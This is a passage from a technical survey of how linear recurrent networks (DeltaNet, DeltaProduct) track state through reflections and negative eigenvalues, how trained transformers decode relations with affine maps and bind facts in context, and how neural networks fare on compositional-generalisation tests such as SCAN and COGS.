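A = I − βkkᵀ and B = βkvᵀ

The added term binds v to k in the same way that a tensor product binds a filler to a role. Suppose the state records that John is in the office, and the next input is "John is in the kitchen." With k = john, v = kitchen and β = 1, the matrix I − kkᵀ deletes whatever the state held for John, and kvᵀ adds the new location. The hand-built persistence rule did not include this deletion. The update is also one step of gradient descent on the error ½‖Hᵀk − v‖², as Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) note in *DeltaProduct*.

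A is the important part for swaps. It multiplies k by 1 − β and leaves every vector perpendicular to k unchanged. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors that stay on the same line, are therefore 1 − β and 1. If β is 0, A changes nothing. If β is 1, it erases the part of the state along k. If β is 2, it reverses that part, which makes A a reflection.

Swapping the first two cups is a reflection, and the matrix I − βkkᵀ equals the swap matrix P when k = (1, −1, 0)/√2 and β = 2. But the original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the same key gives the rows (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so a ball under either of the first two cups ends up half under each, and no later matrix can recover which of the two it started under.

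*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) proves that a linear RNN also cannot compute parity if every eigenvalue is a non-negative real number. Multiplying repeatedly by such a number makes the state settle down or grow steadily, but parity needs it to keep alternating. A factor of −1 makes it alternate. For example, if the state h is 0 or 1, each press of the light switch can replace h with 1 − h.

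Their remedy is to double β, which extends the range of the eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without adding computation. They made the corresponding change to Mamba and trained both networks on parity with sequences of up to 40 symbols. On sequences of 40 to 256 symbols, the original versions did no better than guessing, while the best runs of the new versions were perfect. Parity here covers every symbol, so there is no hidden subset to learn.

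A matrix with real eigenvalues of size at most 1 cannot count in threes, even if some are negative, because applying it repeatedly makes the state settle or alternate between two values. A rotation, which has complex eigenvalues, can cycle through three. The matrix I − βkkᵀ always has real eigenvalues, but it can be a reflection, and two reflections in a row make a rotation. In the example, QP moves every cup to a new place, and applying it three times restores the original order.

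A rearrangement that moves m objects takes at most m − 1 swaps, so at most m − 1 reflections. Rearrangements in S₅ can need four. When Grazzi and colleagues restricted the inputs for S₅ to swaps, a single DeltaNet layer with the extended range learned the task fully. With all 120 rearrangements as inputs, no model got whole sequences right, even at the training length of 32. A five-layer DeltaNet could follow about 50 rearrangements when each was spread over four symbols, which gave the network four reflections per rearrangement.

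### Several reflections per symbol

DeltaProduct builds this idea into the network by applying several DeltaNet updates per symbol. Siems and colleagues trained single-layer versions on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. With the extended eigenvalue range, S₃ needed two updates per symbol and S₅ needed four, as the theory predicts. Networks with eigenvalues limited to [0, 1] failed even at the training length, however many updates they had.

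S₄ took only two updates, although rearranging four objects can take three swaps. Two are enough because the 24 rearrangements of four objects correspond to the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself, and any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. To check whether the trained network used this shortcut, Siems and colleagues examined its β values and keys. In one part of the network, both β values were close to 2 for all 24 rearrangements, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the keys, so gradient descent had apparently found the two-reflection solution.

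Extra layers were a poor substitute for extra updates. Siems and colleagues prove that two DeltaNet layers can solve the word problem of S₃. One layer tracks whether counts are odd or even, and the other uses this to choose its reflections. But the two-layer networks they trained did not learn this solution and performed poorly on S₃, and even five layers were not enough for S₄.

### A hierarchy that matches logics over strings

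Most updates in everyday state tracking are not rearrangements. Overwriting a variable, for example, destroys its old value, so no later update can restore it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts all systems with finitely many states into four nested levels. It relies on Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every such system can be broken down into a cascade of simple parts, where each part's updates may depend on the states of the parts before it.

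| Level | Typical instruction | Matching logic over strings | Networks that can solve every problem at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Set x once and for all | A restricted, backward-looking part of first-order logic | Transformers with fixed numerical precision |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite x with 4 | First-order logic | Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues in [0, 1] |
| Soluble | Add 5 to x, wrapping round at a maximum | First-order logic with counting modulo fixed numbers | Idealised transformers whose precision grows with the length of the input |
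| General finite | Copy y into x, or swap them | Monadic second-order logic | Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues in [−1, 1] |

Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet that also multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1. The idealised transformers divide their attention equally among the positions that score highest. They cannot go beyond the soluble level if the conjecture about circuits is true. The exact level for ordinary transformers depends on details of the arithmetic. If only the attention step uses high precision, they can solve some but not all aperiodic problems.

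In the third column, the positions in a string are the objects, and the formulas can refer to the symbol at each position and to the order of positions. First-order logic is predicate logic whose quantifiers range over single objects. If a lamp has an "on" button and an "off" button, it is lit when

∃x (On(x) and not ∃y (x < y and Off(y)))

That is, "on" was pressed at some point and "off" was not pressed after that. Only the last press matters, so this problem is aperiodic. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) had already shown that networks like Mamba can solve such problems.

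No first-order formula of this sort can determine whether the number of presses is even, which is needed to work out whether a lamp with a single toggle button is on. Monadic second-order logic can, because it also has quantifiers over sets of positions. In a string of only presses, the number of presses is even when there is a set of presses that includes the first press, includes exactly one of every two neighbouring presses, and leaves out the last.

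The match with monadic second-order logic means that, for each formula, some network can determine whether the formula is true of any given string. That network only evaluates its one fixed formula, much as Grefenstette's tensors evaluate sentences in a given situation. It does not take formulas as premises and derive conclusions from them.

### When rounding does the work

The table lists only what each network can certainly do, and Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues in [0, 1] can do more. Grazzi and colleagues proved that such networks cannot compute parity, but their proof assumes exact multiplication, and real computers round. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* gives an example that exploits this rounding. With k = (−3, 4)/5 and β = 1, the matrix I − kkᵀ has the rows (16, 12)/25 and (12, 9)/25.

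Suppose the computer stores only multiples of 1/25 and the state is (9, 8)/25. In units of 1/25, the first new entry is 16·9/25 + 12·8/25 = 5.76 + 3.84. Rounding each product gives 6 + 4 = 10. The second entry is 4.32 + 2.88, which rounds to 4 + 3 = 7. The new state is (10, 7)/25, and the same calculation turns this back into (9, 8)/25. The state alternates forever, so it records whether the number of steps is odd or even.

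In exact arithmetic, the first step would give (9.6, 7.2)/25, and nothing would change after that. The alternation comes entirely from rounding, which is nonlinear, like the threshold, so a network that computes parity this way is not evidence for reading (b). How much these networks can compute using rounding is an open question.

### The StateBench experiments

The same paper introduces StateBench, a set of artificial state-tracking problems at all four levels. Each problem assigns starting values to a few variables, lists updates, and asks for the final values. Every general problem has three easier versions that keep the number of variables and the positions of the updates, so differences in difficulty should come mainly from the kind of update.

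The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet was perfect at the first three levels at every length, with either range of eigenvalues. This is strong evidence that training found a rule for updating the state, since the longest tests were 250 times the longest training length. Its success at the soluble level with eigenvalues in [0, 1] was surprising. The rounding example shows that such a network can handle at least one problem beyond the aperiodic level, but nobody has shown that the trained networks relied on rounding.

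At the general level, both versions learned the training lengths perfectly. The version with eigenvalues in [0, 1] lost accuracy as soon as the problems became longer, while the version with the extended range stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. In theory, a Gated DeltaNet with the extended range can solve these problems at every length, so here too training did not find a solution that the network can represent.

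The form of the problems may be part of the reason. StateBench writes a swap as three copying instructions, using a temporary variable to hold one of the values. If the state lists x and then y, copying y into x is represented by a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). This matrix is not a reflection or any other matrix of the form I − βkkᵀ, so the network has to process several instructions together or encode the variables in some other way.

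Transformers did much worse. They learned the two easiest levels at the training lengths but did not stay accurate on much longer problems. Versions with rotary position embeddings, a standard way to encode input order, stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Versions with no explicit position encoding lost accuracy as soon as problems exceeded the training length. At the general level, transformers did not fully learn even problems of the training length. Hybrids that combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like Gated DeltaNet.

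Being able to represent a solution did not help language models trained on ordinary text much. One such model, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid, uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers, with the extended range, which other recent hybrids such as Qwen 3.5 do not use, according to Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. Like the other pretrained models, it did well at the easiest level but no better than chance on general problems of any length. At the aperiodic level, the two seven-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%. These figures are for whichever of six wordings suited each model best. The same problem was much easier as a list of "magic numbers" than as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet.

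The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to produce the final values instead of choosing from five options. All four did well at the two easier levels. At the soluble and general levels, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

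The paper describes these as reasoning models but does not state whether they could write out intermediate steps or use tools. A model that can run code could solve any of the problems with a short program, and written steps change what a transformer can compute. The commercial results therefore measure reliability on long inputs under unclear conditions, not what the models' layers can do on their own.

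### Learning to track state from code

Most experiments on word problems show the network the correct state after every symbol during training. Language models learn from text, which rarely gives every intermediate state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) therefore turned the word problem of S₅ into Python sessions. The commands rearrange five variables, occasional print statements reveal part of the result, and the network learns by predicting the next token.

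They trained networks with 280 million parameters on sessions of up to 64 commands, with at most eight commands between print statements. They then tested the networks on 128 commands with a print statement every 16. DeltaNet with the extended range tracked the variables reliably in all five training runs. DeltaNet with the original range failed, and so did a transformer. This test only doubles the length, so it is far milder than StateBench's, but the experiment is closer to how language models learn.

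It also provides good evidence about how the network solved the task. Each recurrent layer has several heads with separate states. Only one head in the network consistently set β to about 2, the value that produces a reflection. When Siems and colleagues reduced this head's β values so that it could no longer reflect, the network lost track of the variables. Doing the same to any other head in that layer made no difference.

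### When some updates are hidden

Someone reading a real program's code cannot always tell what happened when it ran. For example, a line might swap two variables only if a random number is below ½. The best a reader can do is keep a probability for each possible state and revise these probabilities when a print statement rules some states out.

The revision is difficult for a linear network. Suppose three possible states have probabilities (0, ½, ½). A random step then moves the system to the first state with probability ½, which gives (½, ¼, ¼). This step is a linear map. If a print statement shows that the system is not in the first state, the first entry must be replaced with 0. That is also linear, but it leaves (0, ¼, ¼), which adds up to only ½. Getting back to (0, ½, ½) requires dividing by the total, which is not linear because the total depends on the entries.

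A linear network can postpone the division until it produces an output, since (0, ¼, ¼) already has the right proportions. But if the same two steps keep repeating, the entries halve each time and eventually round to 0, as with Sato's long chains. In this example, doubling the state after each print statement would prevent the shrinking. In general, though, the right factor depends on the current probabilities, and a matrix chosen from the current symbol alone cannot depend on them.

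Siems and colleagues also consider a more compact encoding, which stores the probability that each place holds each item. A print statement can then write a 1 into the state, so the numbers don't vanish if the program regularly reveals every item. But if the program keeps mixing items 2 and 3 at random and only reveals item 2, the entry for item 3 still halves each time. These calculations, on constructed sequences for two natural encodings, make it likely that nonlinear networks, which can divide at every step, have an advantage on such code. They do not prove that every linear network must fail.

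Nonlinear recurrence also helps with some problems that involve no uncertainty. In experiments by Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, both nonlinear networks and networks of the DeltaNet type learned to multiply long sequences of matrices, while transformers and Mamba did not. But only the nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. With enough numerical precision, nonlinear recurrent networks can solve P-complete problems, which include Horn inference without variables. Linear ones cannot if, as complexity theorists believe, P-complete problems have no fast parallel solutions.

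Nonlinear recurrent layers are slower to train because their steps have to run one after another. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this slowdown by using such layers sparingly. Its nonlinear layer tracked S₃ perfectly on sequences longer than those in training. Replacing a single recurrent layer of a hybrid language model with it gave most of the accuracy gain of replacing them all, with little loss of training speed.

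## Linear maps found inside trained language models

Language models learn by predicting the next token of ordinary text. This training doesn't require a matrix for each relation, but part of what the models compute is close to multiplying by such a matrix.

### Averaging derivatives

Each layer of a transformer computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state. When the model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers add information about Miles Davis to s, the hidden state at the end of his name. The last layer produces another vector, o, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The step from s to o passes through many nonlinear layers. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked how well a single affine map, Ws + b (a linear map plus a constant), could replace this step. Paccanaro and Hinton trained their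 vectors and matrices to fit this kind of equation, whereas Hernandez and colleagues extracted the map from a model that was already trained.

They use derivatives to do so. If F is the model's step from s to o, the Jacobian J_i is the matrix that records how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly, starting from an example s_i. Close to that example,

F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i(s − s_i)

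Hernandez and colleagues calculate this approximation for eight subjects of the same relation. W is the average of J_i, and b is the average of F(s_i) − J_i s_i.

As a one-number example, let F(s) = s², with examples at s = 1 and s = 2. The slopes there are 2 and 4, and the constants are 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 8 = −4, so the averaged map is 3s − 2.5. At s = 1.5 it gives 2, close to the true value of 2.25, but at s = 5 it gives 12.5 instead of 25. The method works only if the model's step is nearly linear across all the subjects of a relation.

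In practice the averaged matrix underestimates how strongly the output depends on the subject, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply it by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model they studied most closely).

### What faithfulness measures

The main measure of success is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that a trumpeter plays the piano, a faithful map also predicts the piano. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model gets right, so in their results a map that matches the model's prediction also gives the correct answer.

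A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, can predict the model's answers fairly well even when those answers are poor. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked the model Llama-3.1-8B whether sentences were subjective. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false classifications. The model's answers scored 0.63 against the true labels, slightly below the 0.64 it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. A linear probe scored 0.88 in predicting the model's answers.

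Faithfulness scores also usually depend only on the first token of the answer. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked the model OLMo-3-7B where 91 people had studied, and its first token was "University" for 54 of them. A map can score well on this relation without distinguishing between universities.

### Which relations have a faithful map

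Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including facts about people and places, common knowledge such as the colours of fruit, and word forms such as past tenses. For 48% of the relations, the linear map matched the model's output on most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, none of the linear methods they tried matched the output more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of dozens of companies.

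The map works much worse when applied to the subject's vector before the early layers have processed it. These nonlinear layers gather the facts about Miles Davis into one vector, and a matrix can extract the instrument only after they have done so.

To test whether the model uses the direction that the map identifies, they ran the map backwards. If o is the output for the trumpet and o′ the output for the guitar, the change to the subject's vector should be

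Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They used an approximate inverse that ignores the directions in which W has little effect. After they added Δs to the vector for Miles Davis, GPT-J predicted "guitar". Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average across all relations. The edits' success is good evidence of causal use, though they chose the layer and the form of the inverse for each relation to maximize the success rate. It doesn't show that the whole step is linear, because an edit only needs to push the model towards the right answer. For almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model.

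The maps can also reveal facts that the model does not output. When Hernandez and colleagues repeated falsehoods such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" in the prompt, GPT-J completed the sentence correctly only 2% of the time. Maps applied to the subject's vector ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

A low score from the derivative-based method does not rule out a linear map. Valer and colleagues trained probes on thousands of sentences, and for tense and truthfulness the probes agreed closely with both models tested. The derivative-based method came close to this only for truthfulness. This suggests that averaging eight derivatives misses some linear structure, although the comparison is not quite even, because the two methods needed different prompts and a probe only chooses between a few fixed answers. The probes show that a linear map can recover the answer from the hidden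 state, but Valer and colleagues did not use interventions to test whether the model recovers it this way.

### What the matrix and the constant contribute

Most of the earlier constructions represent a relation with a matrix, but inside language models the constant added to the matrix product often represents part of the relation too. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) compared maps with and without this constant in GPT-J. Removing it lowered faithfulness from 95% to 90% for 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and from 61% to 40% for other relations.

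Rohweder and colleagues went further and swapped matrices between relations. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so that for Australia, for example, Canberra and Sydney are different answers. They then combined the constant for "capital" with the matrix for "largest city", and the other way round. They did the same with 24 athletes, for the sport a person plays and the position they play in it. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave:

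| Relation of the constant | Cases | With its own matrix | With the other relation's matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The matrix for "largest city" is thus as good at finding capitals as the matrix for "capital", provided the constant comes from "capital". To see how this is possible, suppose multiplying Australia's vector by either matrix adds 2 to the scores of Canberra and Sydney and nothing to the score of Paris. The constant for "capital" then adds 1 to the scores of Canberra and Paris. The totals are 3 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 1 for Paris, so choosing the highest score gives the city that is both Australian and a capital. The calculation implements "and" as a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear choice, much as in Sakama and colleagues'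 program matrices.

However, the matrices are not fully interchangeable. Combining the constant for "capital" with a matrix from "official currency" gave only 6 correct answers. The experiment also covers only two pairs of closely related relations.

### Broad properties instead of distinct relations

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, studied the maps as a group. A matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 rows and columns, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single tensor T that has one index each for the subject, the relation and the object. Contracting T with a vector r for the relation gives that relation's matrix:

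(M_r)_so = Σ_k T_sko r_k

Christ and colleagues built the tensor T from a few much smaller arrays, with fewer than a million numbers in total. It scored higher than the averaged derivatives, but the comparison favours it because it learned from true answers across the whole dataset, while each derivative map used eight examples. They also use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the true answer, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues. The tensor did less well on new facts. Across an enlarged set of 79 relations, its maps were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always giving a relation's most common answer.

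To find out why the maps compress so well, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Three relations concern the gender people associate with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. Each of their maps worked about equally well on the subjects of the other two, scoring around 0.65. Relations whose object is a country formed a similar group. They conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as "country of", rather than distinct relations.

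On this reading, a map for a person's country of birth may not differ much from a map for their country of citizenship. The two countries are the same for most people, so ordinary test data would not reveal the problem. But an inference that confused the two relations would be wrong for someone born in Chile who is now a citizen of Spain.

A map for one relation can work on another with an unrelated meaning. The map for a word's first letter also did well on superlatives, probably because a superlative often begins with the same token as the original adjective.

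The compressed tensor can also produce a matrix for a relation that was not in its training data, given a vector for that relation. With ordinary relations, this worked only when the training data contained a relation so similar that its matrix would have worked just as well. But after training on some arithmetic operations, such as "plus 6" and "times 9", the tensor produced maps for new operations that were right 96% of the time on average. Replacing the vectors for the operations with random ones sharply reduced accuracy on new examples. Christ and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relations may be arranged more regularly than ordinary ones.

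### Predicting which maps will work

Rohweder and colleagues found the same wide spread across relations in OLMo-3-7B. The map's output matched the model's for 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of people's fathers, though the figure for capitals comes from fewer than ten test countries. The match for "mother" was no better than for "father", so the two relations that the ancestor rules start from are among those with the worst maps.

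Rohweder and colleagues predicted the spread in faithfulness without using the relations. Their method takes the derivatives from a neutral prompt such as "France is known for" and applies them to the differences between the subject's vector and those of other entities of the same type. This ranks words by how specifically the model associates them with the subject. Relations tended to have more faithful maps when the model's answers to their questions ranked higher in this list, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. They conclude that whether a map works is "largely a property of what a subject's representation already carries".

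The correlation was weaker in the other six models tested, between 0.43 and 0.69, and it depends on details of the test. In one model, adding a line break before the prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66. In OLMo-3-7B, the maps for two relations with years as answers appeared perfect at first, because both the map and the model predicted the space before the year. Without a correction for this, the correlation would have been 0.42. The number of possible answers also matters. Maps for the gender of a name did better than the method predicted, since there are only two possible answers, while maps for parents did worse.

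### Reading an attribute and applying a rule

These maps resemble unbinding more than inference. The early layers add many facts to the vector for France, including its capital, and the map for "capital" then extracts Paris from that vector. An inference rule would instead derive new facts about any objects that satisfy its premises.

A rule with a variable works the same way for an obscure country as for a famous one, but the maps depend on the subject. The 22 countries in the swapping experiment were nine from the original dataset and 13 rarer in text that Rohweder and colleagues added. OLMo-3-7B can name all 22 capitals, but its map gave the right capital for seven of the first nine and only five of the other 13. Some of its wrong answers were famous cities linked to the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland.

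Hernandez and colleagues' results therefore support a limited version of the claim that networks learn relations as linear maps. Training produces vectors from which an affine map can extract many two-place facts, and for a good share of relations the model's output depends on the directions the map uses. But the nonlinear early layers put the facts into those vectors, and none of these experiments tests inference from premises to a conclusion.

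### Whether two maps can be chained

The relation matrices in earlier sections give new conclusions when multiplied together. To find the capital of the country where a landmark stands, one would apply the map for "country" and then the map for "capital". This is not straightforward with the maps of Hernandez and colleagues. The first map turns a middle-layer vector for the landmark into a last-layer vector from which the model would predict the word "Iraq", but the second map takes a middle-layer vector for Iraq as a subject. The matrices can be multiplied because both vectors have the same number of entries, but there is no reason to expect a meaningful result. Paccanaro and Hinton avoided this problem by using the same vector for a person as subject and as object.

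One could decode the word "Iraq" and feed it back into the model, but that is a nonlinear step and amounts to asking two separate questions. A direct test would fit a third affine map, from last-layer vectors back to middle-layer ones, and check whether the three maps applied in sequence give the right answers for pairs of relations that were not fitted together. The experiments described so far use one relation's map at a time or mix parts of two, but do not apply one after the other.

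Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, studied something closer to the second half of such a chain. They used questions about the country where a celebrity was born, such as what its calling code is. At each layer, they measured how strongly the hidden state pointed to each of 117 countries. They then fitted a matrix that used these 117 numbers to predict the model's final scores for the possible answers.

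From about two thirds of the way through the network, the matrices explained more than half of the variation in the final scores on average. In one model, they explained 86% for the first digit of calling codes. Each matrix maps countries to answers, as a relation matrix does, but its input is a mixture of countries. If the middle layers point mainly to one country and slightly to two others, the three matching answers get higher final scores, in roughly the same order. The pattern also appeared when the questions were about invented people, so it does not depend on the model knowing where the person was born.

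This evidence is only correlational, because Shalev and colleagues did not test whether changing the country scores changes the answer. They also fitted each matrix to the two-step questions, so the result does not show that a map derived from simple questions about countries would work as the second step.

A model may also answer a two-step question without computing the intermediate answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) says it is unclear whether models break such questions into steps or encode the combined relation. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found signs of both. They decoded the hidden states of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model layer by layer. When the model had to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth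 year of a film's director, it produced correct answers with no detectable trace of the director.

The second pattern was more common when a simple map linked the question to the answer. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick tried to get from each input's vector to its final answer's vector by adding the same vector. The success of this method accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks in how visible the intermediate answer was. The success of general linear maps was a weaker predictor. A simple map for a two-step relation can therefore be a sign that the model skips the intermediate step rather than multiplying two maps.

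### Binding facts in the prompt

The facts so far came from training. A fact that first appears in the prompt needs binding on the spot. If the prompt states that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok, the model has to keep track of who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding matching tags to the vectors of things that belong together. Roughly, the hidden states are

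alice + t₁, paris + u₁, bob + t₂, bangkok + u₂

where t₁ matches u₁ and t₂ matches u₂. These tags are the binding vectors. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between t₁ and t₂ by averaging over many prompts and used it to exchange Alice's and Bob's tags. The model then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok. When they exchanged the cities' tags as well, the original answers returned. The model therefore uses the tags causally.

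Attaching a tag takes only addition, unlike binding with a tensor product. Addition is enough because each token keeps its own hidden state, so the model does not have to add all the bindings into one vector. Attention, the mechanism that copies information between tokens, matches the tags. It compares tokens with a bilinear score, then turns the scores into weights with exponentials and a division, a nonlinear step. Once the weights are fixed, the copying is linear.

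In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found through interventions that, besides using tags of this kind, models retrieve a bound item by its position in the list. Position becomes unreliable for the middle items of long lists, where the models rely more on the items' content.

Propositional probes use binding to translate hidden states into logical facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced them in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). One set of probes identifies names, jobs and other attributes in the hidden states. A bilinear score then measures how well each name and job match, and the best match gives facts such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The probes were trained on simple template sentences but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They often recovered the right facts even when a malicious instruction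 in the prompt made the model answer falsely. The probes produce the predicate logic notation, and the model does not necessarily use such facts as premises.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), by Yang, Campbell and colleagues, comes closer to rules with variables. It studies patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, whatever the items are. The paper identifies three groups of attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. Heads in the early layers replace each item with a code for its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict the next role from the earlier examples, and later heads look up the item that fills it. Transferring the activity of these heads between prompts changed the model's predictions in the expected ways, which is evidence that the model uses this activity to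 make its predictions.

Here the variable is a role code that attention attaches to an item and later uses to retrieve it. The heads copy information linearly, but what they copy depends on nonlinear comparisons between tokens, so the mechanism fits reading (c) of the claim. The rule is much simpler than the ancestor rules because it rearranges items without joining two facts through a shared person.

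## Whether trained networks handle new combinations of known parts

A rule with a variable applies to anything that can take the variable's place. Someone who knows what "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" mean can therefore carry out "jump twice" the first time they hear it. Systematic generalisation means correctly handling parts from training in new combinations. Tensor products allow this by design, but Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed that neural networks in general are not guaranteed to do it, so researchers have to test for it.

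### From "jump twice" to hedgehogs

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni turned this example into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 short commands, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump opposite left", for example, becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. In one version, the network trains on "jump" only by itself, but on all the simple and combined commands for the other actions. It must then carry out commands that combine "jump" with other words.

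Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, and the best got 1.2% of these commands right. When they instead held out a random fifth of all commands, the best network got 99.8% right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. The networks could therefore handle new commands, but they failed when the training examples for one word differed systematically from those for similar words.

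The best network got 90.3% right when "turn left" was instead the command that appeared only on its own. The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so it appeared in many contexts in training, while JUMP appeared in only one. Adding combined "jump" commands to the training data also raised accuracy, to 38.3% with 8 commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, asked networks to translate English sentences into predicate logic. In slightly simplified notation, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

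hedgehog(x₁), cake(x₄), eat.agent(x₂, x₁), eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

where x₂ is the event of eating, x₁ is the one who eats and x₄ is what gets eaten. "Hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Across 21 cases of this sort, transformers and recurrent networks averaged between 16% and 35%, compared with 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence.

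New structures were harder than new uses of a word. In one test of new structures, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in the training data but as subjects in the test. Some of the errors may have little to do with meaning, though. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas strongly affect the scores.

### Practice on many small languages

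Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer but changed how it was trained. Each training problem, called an episode, used a tiny invented language with randomly generated rules. The network received 14 instructions with their answers and had to produce the answers to new ones in the same language. This is meta-learning, because the network practises learning new languages instead of learning a single one.

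After 100,000 training episodes, the network's weights were frozen. The network and 25 people then received the same new language, in which "dax" stands for a red circle and "fep" means "three times", so "dax fep" is three red circles. People's answers followed the language's rules 80.7% of the time. The network's answers followed them 82.4% of the time when it sampled at random from its predictions, and always when it gave its top answer. The similarity to people is partly by design, because the training answers included typical human errors at roughly the human rate.

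For SCAN, Lake and Baroni changed the meanings of the words from one episode to the next, so the network had to work them out from the examples. The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% on the "jump" test, and from 6.08% to 0.87% on the 18 COGS cases that involve new uses of words. The network got everything wrong on the three COGS cases with new sentence structures and on SCAN commands that need longer action sequences than any in training.

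Most of the progress on COGS came from differences in the networks or their training other than meta-learning. Kim and Linzen's best network, trained without meta-learning, averaged 35% over 21 equally large cases, so it got at most 41% on the 18 word cases. The ordinary transformer that Lake and Baroni used for comparison, also trained without meta-learning, got about 94% on those 18.

The new method trained networks directly on the skill in question, learning a word from a few examples and then combining it with others. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method succeeds only if a new episode resembles the training episodes.

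### How far the practice carries

Woydt and Wüst (2025) later argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that the method works only in a very narrow set-up. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the network struggles with rules even slightly outside its training distribution.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. Their retrained transformer scored 95.2% on the standard test of 200 new languages. But 178 of these languages had the same combination of rule forms as a training language, and only one contained a form that never occurred in training, so the test mostly required the network to fit new words into familiar patterns.

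Accuracy was lower when the patterns varied, and it fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as instructions grew from two words to eight, although training covered all these lengths. In training, every function word put at least two copies of its arguments in the answer. The transformer got 0% on a simpler form of rule that uses just one copy, for example if "dax fep" meant a single red circle. It also failed to chain two rules that it applied correctly one at a time. A bigger network is unlikely to fix this, since doubling the transformer's width raised its standard score by only 2.1 percentage points.

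Researchers still use SCAN and COGS, and both appear in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026). But web text contains "jump" in many combinations, so "jump twice" is not new to a language model trained on it. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, cite a 2025 result that pretrained models have no trouble with phrases like "the cake on the table" as subjects in COGS. Such subjects had already appeared in the ordinary text these models were trained on.

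A fair test of a language model therefore needs invented words or control over part of its training. *DecompSR* (2025) rewrote spatial puzzles in nonsense words and introduced the words through examples. GPT-4o and o4-mini showed some ability to use the new words on one-step puzzles, but did no better than guessing on puzzles with two or more steps. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

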